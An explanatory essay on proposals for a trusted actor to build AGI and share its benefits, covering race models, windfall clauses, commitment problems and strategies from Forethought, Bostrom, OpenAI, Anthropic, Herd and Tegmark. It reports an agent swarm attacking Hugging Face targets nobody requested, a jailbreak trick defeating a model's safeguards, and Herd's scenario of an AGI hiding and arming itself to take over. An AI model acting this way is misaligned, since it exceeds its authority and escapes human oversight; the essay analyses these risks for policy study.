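# Should Trusted Actors Build AGI and Share Its Benefits, and Who Could Be Trusted to Do So?

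## What is the proposal, and what problem is it meant to solve?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can. Companies are competing to build it, and many people in US politics and industry describe the competition as a race against China. Some philosophers, policy researchers and AI developers would replace the race with a bargain. A group that others have reason to trust would build AGI, and everyone else would hold off from building their own in return for a guaranteed share of the gains. These shared-benefit proposals respond to worries that competitors in a hurry will build something nobody can control, and that the winner will use AGI to dominate everyone else.

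### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Some definitions of AGI are more demanding than others. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a plan from the research group Forethought, requires a system to do essentially all economically useful tasks, and to do them more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. If a system outperformed accountants, programmers and lawyers but cost twice their salaries to run, it might well meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet Forethought's. The definition would matter under Forethought's draft treaty, which would require permanent arrangements to follow within five years of AGI. An expert committee might therefore have to rule on whether AGI had arrived.

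Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it could be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs. AGI might lead to superintelligence quickly, because a system that can do all cognitive work can also do AI research. It could help design a better successor, which could then do the same job faster, with the process repeating from there. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to get through procurement and production, which would slow any economic upheaval.

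A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Models lose this status quickly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, was a frontier model in early 2026 but no longer is. Forethought's plan would restrict the training of frontier models, but would not restrict spam filters or translation apps.

Alignment means getting an AI to want the right things, but people use the word for two different aims. An intent-aligned AI reliably tries to do what its controllers want. A value-aligned AI pursues good ends even if its controllers want something else. If a president ordered an AI to plan the indefinite postponement of an election, an intent-aligned AI would draft the plan and a value-aligned one would refuse. A great deal therefore depends on who gives an intent-aligned AI its orders. Value alignment raises the difficulty earlier, because someone has to decide which ends count as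 good and everyone else has to live with that decision.

### Why people fear a race

Safety work takes time, so a team that spends six months testing its system can lose to a team that skips the tests. If the first to finish gets most of the benefit, every team has a reason to cut back on safety work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) expected most of the harm from competition to come from this "downgrade of precaution" and comparatively little from fighting. The problem would therefore arise even among companies and university labs that would never attack one another. Competitors who distrust each other would also share fewer ideas about how to keep AI under control.

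How much safety a race would destroy is debatable. *Superintelligence 28*, a post written for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that the winner has to live in the world it has made, so spending nothing on safety would undermine the value of winning. Racers will therefore probably spend too little on safety, but not necessarily the bare minimum. The post also includes a sharper objection from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who doubted that safety and capability conflict in practice. Customers may reward careful firms, and an AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful at all. This is a good reason to expect firms to fix faults that customers notice, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix faults that would appear only once a system had become very powerful.

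The other fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. An episode of the podcast Clearer Thinking compared this to a group with guns meeting a group with swords. If a superintelligence could invent weapons that its owner's rivals could not even imagine, second place might be worth nothing. Bostrom described how a nation falling behind its rival could be tempted to strike before it is too late, and how the leader, expecting this, could be tempted to strike first.

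Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about whether AI would give anyone such a lead. Some worry that advanced AI could locate an enemy's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence, which would cancel the enemy's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Whoever is right, a government that fears a disarming strike may be quicker to shoot in a crisis.

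Talk of a race can also help to create one. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to reach AGI first. President Trump has said that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues, who quote both, think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and warn the United States against provoking it into doing so.

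### Four claims in one proposal

The bargain bundles together four claims that a person could accept or reject one at a time:

1. Someone should build AGI.
2. The builder should be a trusted actor.
3. Others should refrain from building their own.
4. The gains should be shared.

Forethought's plan contains all four. A coalition of democracies that includes the United States would build AGI and, eventually, superintelligence. Its members would ban training frontier models outside the project. Countries outside the coalition that also stopped training them would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the equity, cheap access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

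Many people in the industry take the first claim for granted, so it is easy to overlook. Bostrom saw considerations on both sides. If superintelligence arrives later, there is more time to work out how to control it. But a controlled superintelligence could remove other threats to human survival, so if those threats are large enough, waiting is also dangerous.

A trusted actor might be a company, a state or a coalition, and people disagree about how to test whether one can be trusted. How many people build AGI is separate from how many have a say in it. Bostrom's extreme case was a project that employed a single scientist but had all of humanity as its sponsors, represented by the United Nations General Assembly.

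The third claim is about giving the builder time. Even a generous, careful builder has to hurry if a rival is close behind. For this reason, Forethought wants the builder to have at least a short monopoly, and highly values being able to halt development at crucial points, even if only for months.

Bostrom argued for the fourth claim on grounds of fairness. Whoever builds a superintelligence puts everyone on the planet at risk, including people who never agreed to it, and those who carry the risk should get at least part of the reward. He also argued that people have less reason to fight over who builds it if they gain no matter who does. Plans differ in what they would share, which can be money, ownership, access to AI, computing power or a voice in decisions.

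The third and fourth claims fit together awkwardly because other countries would have to refrain from building AGI before they received their share of the benefits. Suppose a country closes its AGI programme in return for a tenth of the future proceeds. Ten years later, the builder has AGI and decides to keep the money. The country cannot restart its programme in time, and it has no court or army that could make the builder pay. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because nobody can hold one side to its promise once that side becomes powerful. Forethought's plan guards against this problem even among allies. It would spread the project's data centres across the founding members and give all their leaders access to kill switches, in case the United States took full control after creating AGI.

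### The main rival answers

People who want their own side to win the race to AGI accept the first claim and think their side already satisfies the second. They would outpace or hold back their rivals without asking for consent, then share the benefits on whatever terms they chose. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, state this view in terms of self-interest, as the claim that powerful nations in particular do best for themselves by building highly capable AI first. They reject the view, arguing that it underrates the risks, overrates what the winner would get and overlooks the alternatives.

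Others would rely on many competing developers. They agree that people should build AGI, and often that the gains should spread widely, but they do not want a single builder, so they do not need others to promise not to build it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, describes an arrangement that can take this form. One or more companies develop AGI under government rules, and investors anywhere in the world, including rival governments, can buy shares. With several companies, the gains are shared but competitors do not have to hold back, which Bostrom thinks is already fairly close to the current situation. With one company, the arrangement is closer to the bargain, since governments could hold competitors back, for instance by restricting their access to advanced chips. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. People who prefer several developers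 usually do so because they fear concentrated power. Forethought, which supports a joint project, also lists that risk among its main hesitations when it compares its own plan with well-regulated private companies.

A third camp says that nobody should build AGI yet. Its members reject the first claim, at least for now, and apply the third to everyone, including the trusted actor. They can still think that a trusted builder and a fair division would be good ideas later, once researchers know how to align a superintelligence. They disagree with the bargain largely over its timing and over whether any builder could be trustworthy enough before the alignment problem is solved.

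### Where the idea came from

The idea of putting a dangerous technology under common control is older than AI research. The United States proposed it for atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946. For AGI, the most influential early statement is Bostrom's "common good principle" of 2014, which holds that superintelligence should be developed "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and should serve "widely shared ethical ideals".

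As it stands, this is mostly the fourth claim. The principle doesn't specify who should build superintelligence or require anyone to stop. Bostrom chose a moral norm over a treaty partly because few people then took superintelligence seriously enough to negotiate about it, and partly because a formal joint project might speed the technology up. But he wanted the norm in place early, because a promise to share is a kind of insurance for every competitor while nobody knows who will get there first. Once one competitor is clearly ahead, it has much less to gain from promising. A company could adopt the norm cheaply through a "windfall clause", under which shareholders keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, say a trillion dollars a year, and humanity as a whole receives the rest. Bostrom added that the guarantee is worth something only if people can trust the commitment.

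The following year, a group of researchers and investors set out to become the trusted actor themselves. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit that would work to benefit "humanity as a whole" and build value "for everyone rather than shareholders". Nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, so the founders wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interest. Their backers committed $1 billion. The announcement includes the second and fourth claims but not the third, because the founders expected to collaborate freely and share any patents with the world, and asked nobody to hold back.

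That announcement originally called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015) reproduced this wording on the day in *OpenAI Announced*, and it also appears in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015). The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", so it no longer makes safety a limit on how widely to spread the technology.

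OpenAI's 2018 Charter applied a version of the third claim to OpenAI itself. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, and the Charter appoints no outsider to judge whether a rival is value-aligned or how near it is to success. The Charter also commits OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so the company meant to keep competing until that condition was met. In *Our principles*, a newer statement, OpenAI's chief executive Altman (2026) does not repeat the pledge, but he expects periods of working with governments and other AGI efforts to solve safety problems before going further.

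### How close AGI is

Forecasts of AGI made in 2026 range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because definitions differ. The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, complains that this makes the prediction impossible to score, and compares it with the expert panel's forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel's median date is 2050, but its target is demanding: AI that beats the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a human costs. The AI Futures Project's forecasts fall in between. In January, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had a median date for AGI of December 2030, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*. By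 April, he had moved his forecast for an earlier milestone, the full automation of coding at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened its forecasts slightly again. Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, along with the general public, while the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. Bostrom hoped competitors would promise to share because none of them knew who would win, but if the earlier dates are right, they have little time left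 to do so.

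## Why would sharing the gains make a race safer?

If two companies are racing to build AGI and each will go bankrupt if the other wins, both will take big risks to avoid losing. If the loser could count on a third of the profits, losing would be less disastrous, and neither company would risk as much to avoid it. This is the incentive argument for sharing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically, and with a small addition to the model we can calculate how large the loser's share would have to be for this to work.

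### The model

Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so only the winner's precautions affect the risk.

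A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's safe victory.

μ determines how much cutting corners affects who wins. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 point to a team's score. If μ is 10, the teams' capabilities will usually differ by more than that, so recklessness rarely changes the winner. If μ is 0.1, the most reckless team nearly always wins.

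Now take two teams, neither of which knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since both teams know the same things, both choose the same s, and each wins half the time. This s is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing its own choice alone. To find it, suppose one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε.

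- **The gain.** Trimming changes the result only if the team was going to lose by less than ε, and the chance of that is ε/μ. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, so winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ.
- **The cost.** The team was going to win half the time anyway. In those cases its AI is now more likely, by ε, to cause a disaster. The expected cost is ε/2.

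At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/2 and s = μ/(2e). Safety can't go above 1, so in general s = min(1, μ/(2e)), and the risk of disaster is 1 − s.

### How much sharing is enough?

Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Their model does not include payments, but payments are easy to add. Let σ (sigma) be what the loser gets as a fraction of what the winner gets, so that σ = 1 − e.

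With μ = 1, the risk of disaster is 50% if the loser gets nothing, 33% if the loser gets a quarter as much as the winner, and zero if the loser gets half as much. With μ = 0.5, where recklessness gives a bigger advantage, giving the loser half as much only lowers the risk from 75% to 50%. The loser would have to get three quarters as much as the winner to bring it to zero. A share large enough to make one race safe can therefore be much too small for another. Nobody knows what μ is for AGI, so these percentages are not forecasts.

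A half share here means that the loser ends up with half as much as the winner. If the loser's share comes out of a fixed sum, the winner has to hand over only a third of the prize.

The more teams there are, the more the winner has to share to make the race safe. With n teams the equation becomes s = μ/(en). If μ = 1 and each loser gets half of what the winner gets, the risk is zero with two teams but 60% with five. To remove the risk with five teams, each loser would need 80% of what the winner gets, which would leave the winner with about a quarter of a fixed prize. Armstrong and colleagues would rather encourage teams to merge.

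### What the teams know

The calculation so far depends on nobody knowing how capable anyone is. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens if each team knows its own capability, and if everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| Loser's payoff compared with the winner's | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
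|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| A quarter | 33% | 62% | 56% |
| Half | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three quarters | 0% | 47% | 23% |

If a team knows only its own capability, a weak team cuts corners on safety because it is unlikely to win otherwise, and when both teams are weak, a reckless one wins. If everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. The leader sets its safety at its lead divided by e, so a team that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions. Sharing reduces the risk in every column but eliminates it only in the first, and AI companies that publish test results for their models know far more about each other than the teams in that column do.

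If each team knows only its own capability and μ is high enough, adding teams instead makes the race safer, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a higher score only improves a team's odds. The more luck matters, the less a team gains by cutting corners on safety, and the race usually gets safer. Luck also changes the result about information. Unless a small lead nearly guarantees a win, the race is safer when every team's capability is public than when each team knows only its own, because teams that can see they are far apart compete less.

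Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles in a hurry, then discovered in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have prevented that race, though a single case chosen to illustrate a model is weak evidence for it. The most important result for sharing is that more enmity never makes the two sides in their model more careful, whatever each side knows.

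### Would the winner want to pay?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the same race. The clause commits the winner to giving a fixed fraction of its prize to good causes. A firm values that donation equally whether it wins or loses, so it has less to gain from winning. The pledge therefore makes a dangerous race safer, as long as the firms prefer the donation to a disaster. Whether the winner would be willing to pay is a separate problem.

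A leader can gain from such a pledge even though it expects to win and have to share the prize. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader's lead is so small that, without a pledge, it would run a 50% risk of disaster. Suppose also that firms value a prize given to good causes at 60% of one they keep. A pledge of 62.5% of the prize would then make it worthwhile for the leader to be completely safe. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, because the certainty of a smaller prize is better than equal chances of the full prize and disaster. Firms gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous. A leader so far ahead that it would be safe without a pledge can only lose by signing one.

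Every firm would benefit from a safer race whether or not it had signed a contract to share the gains, so each might wait for the others to sign first. Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that binds no firm until all have signed.

Bova and colleagues call the pledge credible because firms would rarely want to withdraw from it when they learned who was ahead. But the winner has a reason to break the pledge after the race. Once the leader in the example has won safely, its payoff is 1 if it keeps everything and 0.75 if it honors the pledge. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

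Rivals who foresee this will discount the promise. With two teams and μ = 1 again, a promise to give the loser half as much as the winner reduces the risk to zero if both teams believe it. If they think there is an even chance that the winner will pay, the promise is worth only a quarter of what the winner gets, and the risk is 33%. If they think the chance is one in ten, the risk is 47%, only slightly lower than with no promise.

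### Gains that cannot be divided

Some of the gains from AGI are divisible. A winner can split profits, hand out shares or sell cheap access to its AI. Other gains are positional, meaning their value comes from being ahead of someone else. If two countries each want to be the stronger one, they can't split that gain.

Bova and colleagues assume that the prize is divisible. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat races for powerful technologies as bargaining over how to divide a prize, because the winner may gain so much power over the loser. They quote Vladimir Putin's prediction that the leader in AI will be "the ruler of the world". They say enmity can be high either because two states are already rivals or because the technology would let the winner threaten the loser's security. The US government feared a German atomic bomb so much that it overrode some of its own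 scientists' worries about safety, and a promise of money from Germany would not have changed that. The US would presumably have taken fewer risks in a race against Britain.

Ideological dislike of a rival is just as hard to overcome by sharing the gains. According to *Against racing to AGI*, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. Someone who believes this will not mind a Chinese victory any less because China shares the gains.

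Suppose two teams in the model have an enmity of 0.8, of which 0.3 is lost profit and 0.5 is fear, wounded pride and dislike. If μ = 0.5 and neither team knows its own or the other's capability, the risk of disaster is 69%. If the winner compensated the loser for all of the lost profit, enmity would fall to 0.5 and the risk to 50%. Sharing more profit would lower the risk further only if money can also make up for fear and dislike.

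The argument for sharing is therefore stronger for companies, which mostly compete for profit, than for governments that fear each other. Rendall and colleagues expect that if one state could take over the world, this would set off an intense security dilemma, in which each side's attempts to protect itself frighten the other. Frightened governments would need limits on what the winner could do to them, such as the promise in Forethought's plan not to violate other countries' sovereignty. They would have to believe that promise too, since it would still come from whoever becomes most powerful.

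### Does caution always cost speed?

In the 2013 model, a team gives up one point of its score for each point of safety, but real safety research may not work like this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a common argument that progress in alignment depends on progress in frontier AI, because researchers need powerful systems to study and may need them as research assistants. If that is right, a slower race also means slower safety research, and sharing would improve safety less than the model implies. They present this as an argument that people who favour racing could make, but conclude that a race would make safety research less effective.

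Safety research can even make a disaster more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn more about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. In one example, enmity is fairly low and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time it is deployed, both states can hold back until the laggard catches up or one of them masters the technology. If researchers reduce that chance to below about 17%, both states deploy it immediately, and the overall risk of disaster rises.

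Lower enmity never raises the overall risk in this model, which favors sharing, but it can change which competitor is dangerous. When enmity is high, a laggard that could still win may gamble on a technology it barely understands, and the race becomes safer if it catches up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* explains that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. Some of the benefit of sharing would therefore come from making a competitor in second place less desperate, and paying a state with no chance of winning would do much less to reduce the risk.

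### When rivals can respond to each other

Teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once. Real competitors can watch each other and change course, which may let them slow down without any payments. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of that research.

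Whether the firms race or slow down depends on the disaster rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing flat out whatever the rival does is not an equilibrium, because a leader would do better to slow down for a while even if its rival never did. Between these cutoffs, a permanent slowdown and an all-out race are both equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

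Less rivalry does not always help here. Suppose the disaster rate doesn't depend on how far AI has outrun safety research. If β falls from 1 to 0.5, so that the firms do each other less harm, the lower cutoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and a mutual slowdown becomes harder to sustain. Firms that hurt each other badly gain little by racing neck and neck, so they have more reason to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh do not model profit-sharing, which would also reduce what a firm gains by pulling ahead, so this doesn't prove that sharing would backfire. But it does mean that the 2013 rule that less enmity leads to less risk may fail once firms can respond to each other's moves.

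Secrecy also makes a slowdown harder. If firms can develop models internally for months before others find out, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Firms trying to slow down together therefore need to know more about each other, although Armstrong and colleagues worried about teams knowing too much.

Researchers also disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would make rivals stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher risk favours restraint, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. But in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. It would hit both of them whoever caused it, so its size gives neither a reason to let the other go first. If that is right, warnings about AI will not slow a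 race, and reducing the gap between what the winner and the loser get looks more promising.

The kind of benefit the leader shares may matter as much as the amount. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) compares sharing cash with sharing technology. Its model takes its name from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power and checks that they are not building bombs. In the model, a laggard agrees to stop its own research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, both go back to racing.

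Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop its research in cases where paying it cash would fail. Once the laggard is too far behind to catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard would foresee this and restart its programme while it still had a chance, so the leader, expecting that, never makes the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. The advantage over cash is largest when ordinary AI is advancing quickly but the decisive breakthrough is a long way off. Under other conditions cash works just as well, and sometimes only cash works.

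Whether a deal is possible also depends on the size of the gap. In one high-stakes example, a laggard one step behind would rather race, and a leader three or more steps ahead would rather not share, so only a gap of two steps allows a deal. Even then, the deal covers only the discoveries made before the decisive breakthrough. When the leader makes that breakthrough, it keeps it for itself, and the laggard can no longer threaten to catch up. From then on, the winner receives a benefit in every period and the loser suffers a loss.

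## Should a trusted group try to get there first?

If a deal lasts only until someone makes the decisive breakthrough, everyone else depends on the goodwill of whoever makes it. Some people conclude that a group with decent intentions should make it first and then share the gains while in a position of strength. This would reverse the order of the bargain, because rivals would give up their own programmes after the group had won, not before.

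### What happens if AGI spreads

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the alignment researcher Seth Herd (2024) argues that AGI could still lead to disaster even if researchers learn to make it do what its owner wants. He asked readers to talk him out of this view.

Herd expects the first AGIs to be intent-aligned, meaning they follow their owners' instructions, because people who run AGI projects like power and such an AI is probably easier to build than one with good values of its own. The danger would then come from the owners. The first owner could try a "pivotal act", a decisive step that stops anyone else from building AGI. But Herd expects AI to improve gradually, so the first AGI would not have a vastly superior weapon. It would have to hack into rival projects, sabotage them and then watch the whole world for new ones. That could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owner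 might not dare to try it.

If nobody acts, more and more people will own an AGI that can improve itself. Eventually, one of them will tell it to hide, build factories that build more factories, and invent weapons until it can take over. Herd compares this to a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the others, though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Here the number of players keeps growing, and there is only one round because whoever attacks first probably wins. Decent owners will hesitate to risk mass destruction, so the worst owner is likely to move first.

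The risk of an attack grows with the number of owners. Suppose, for illustration, that each owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of ordering an attack, whatever the others do. With nine owners, as many as there are nuclear powers, the chance of at least one attack in 20 years is 16%. With 100 owners, it is 86%. Herd thinks the world could survive a handful of governments with superintelligence, but not indefinitely.

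After discussing the post with readers, Herd concluded that the first owners would probably see all this and attempt a pivotal act despite the risks. He hopes they will declare a global moratorium on AGI, enforce it with their own AGI and as little force as possible, and share the benefits widely to win other governments' support. They would then use their AGI to solve value alignment and hand control to a superintelligence with good values before someone ruthless took over.

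One reader replied that Herd's claims contradict each other, because if the first attacker wins, it must be able to stop new AGIs from appearing, so a pivotal act can't be that hard. Herd answered that a pivotal act can be feasible but bloody enough that decent people put it off, leaving it to someone worse. Another reader objected to the last step, because nobody agrees on the right values and a superintelligence that acted on the wrong ones might be impossible to correct. That reader had more hope for an intent-aligned AI that took orders from a UN commission.

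Herd's argument explains well why the first owners would want a moratorium. Its weak point is that nobody could make those owners keep their promise to share. The argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. If defenders could reliably find hidden AGIs and block their weapons, the spread of AGI would be much less dangerous.

### A coalition of democracies

Other writers think the United States and its allies should get there first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the free world's survival was at stake. Rendall and colleagues quote his reason for thinking that racing could make AI safer: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a safety problem and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner wanted the United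 States to build such a lead and then use it to set up an international safety regime.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, added an offer to share AI's benefits. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated until even they would do better to "give up competing with democracies" and take the benefits. Amodei compared this to Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes the plan at length in *The Hopium Wars* (2024).

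This is a shared-benefit proposal, but the coalition would set the terms after it had gained an advantage, and it would offer benefits in exchange for political support. A country that stopped training frontier models would be in good standing under Forethought's plan, but it might get nothing from Amodei's coalition if it stayed neutral.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) sets the strategy's target at a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by 2028, when the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In its good scenario, the United States closes the loopholes in its chip export controls and stops "distillation attacks", in which Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts and train their own models on the answers they get from American models. Democracies then have a year or two to set rules before China has anything comparable. In the bad scenario, the loopholes stay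 open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts them to use faster and sells them more cheaply than the United States does, and its government automates surveillance and repression that used to require large numbers of people.

The paper also argues that a big lead is good for safety, because if the two countries are close, companies will release models sooner and governments will be afraid to regulate them. This fits the 2013 race model when everyone's capability is public. Anthropic adds that Chinese labs are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 had published any safety test results. A US government centre found that one DeepSeek model obeyed 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse, but weaker evidence about whether a Chinese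 lab could keep control of an AGI.

The incentive offered to other countries has shrunk since 2024. The paper calls for the United States to export its AI around the world and supports talking to Chinese experts about safety, but it does not promise anyone a share of the gains. Other countries would mostly get American AI by buying it. Anthropic sells AI and would benefit from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, which is a reason to check its claims carefully.

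RAND, a think tank that does a lot of work for the US government, puts more weight on keeping options open. In its "Freedom of Action" strategy, summarised by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND seeks an American advantage but admits that nobody knows how the path to superintelligence will go. The United States would spend money now on AI safety, ways to verify future agreements and sharing the benefits, so that it could still change course later.

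### From scaling quickly to slowing down

In June 2026, Amodei still described cooperation mainly as an alliance of democracies that used export controls, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Three months later, he called for AI companies to slow down.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Since the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposes three steps:

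1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Developers can pace AI development without halting it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment in the weak models of the time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes that even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

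*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because China could pull ahead if they slowed any further. He thinks a Chinese lead would be dangerous even if China kept control of its AI, since China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Amodei's wish for a year or two is hard to reconcile with the American lead, which Anthropic's own paper had put at "at least several months". The United States would use up its lead before he got that time unless China also slowed down or export controls extended the lead to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic is aiming for.

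*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turns the idea into principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, audits and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

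The two essays therefore keep the earlier strategy's support for an American lead and export controls, but drop its call to scale up quickly. They add outside checks on the builder and an attempt to work with governments that the 2024 essay mainly proposed to isolate.

The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed the first essay, but others criticized it. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that the company asking everyone to slow down was winning at the time. Supporters of racing complained instead that the plan would help China, as in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering", according to *Beijing calls the AI slowdown a Cold War playbook* (Linford, 2026).

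### The case against racing

Herd assumes that researchers will solve intent alignment, but Tegmark thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it, in which case it won't matter who builds it. He calls this a "suicide race" because, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, both sides lose if either builds AGI it can't control. He expects that if the United States tries to win, China will race too and both will cut corners.

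Tegmark doesn't believe companies have a plan for controlling AGI that they can't reveal to competitors, as they might claim. A company that might lose the race would much rather its rival's AGI were under control, so it has a strong reason to publish a method that works. He would pause AGI until developers can give numerical safety guarantees, as makers of jet engines must, while moving at full speed on "tool AI", meaning controllable systems for specific jobs.

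A commenter on his post suggested that the two camps mainly disagree about which disaster is more likely. A democratic lead will appeal to people who fear permanent dictatorship more than losing control of AI, but not to those who fear losing control more. In his recent essays, Amodei takes loss of control very seriously but still believes that careful developers can make the risk very small.

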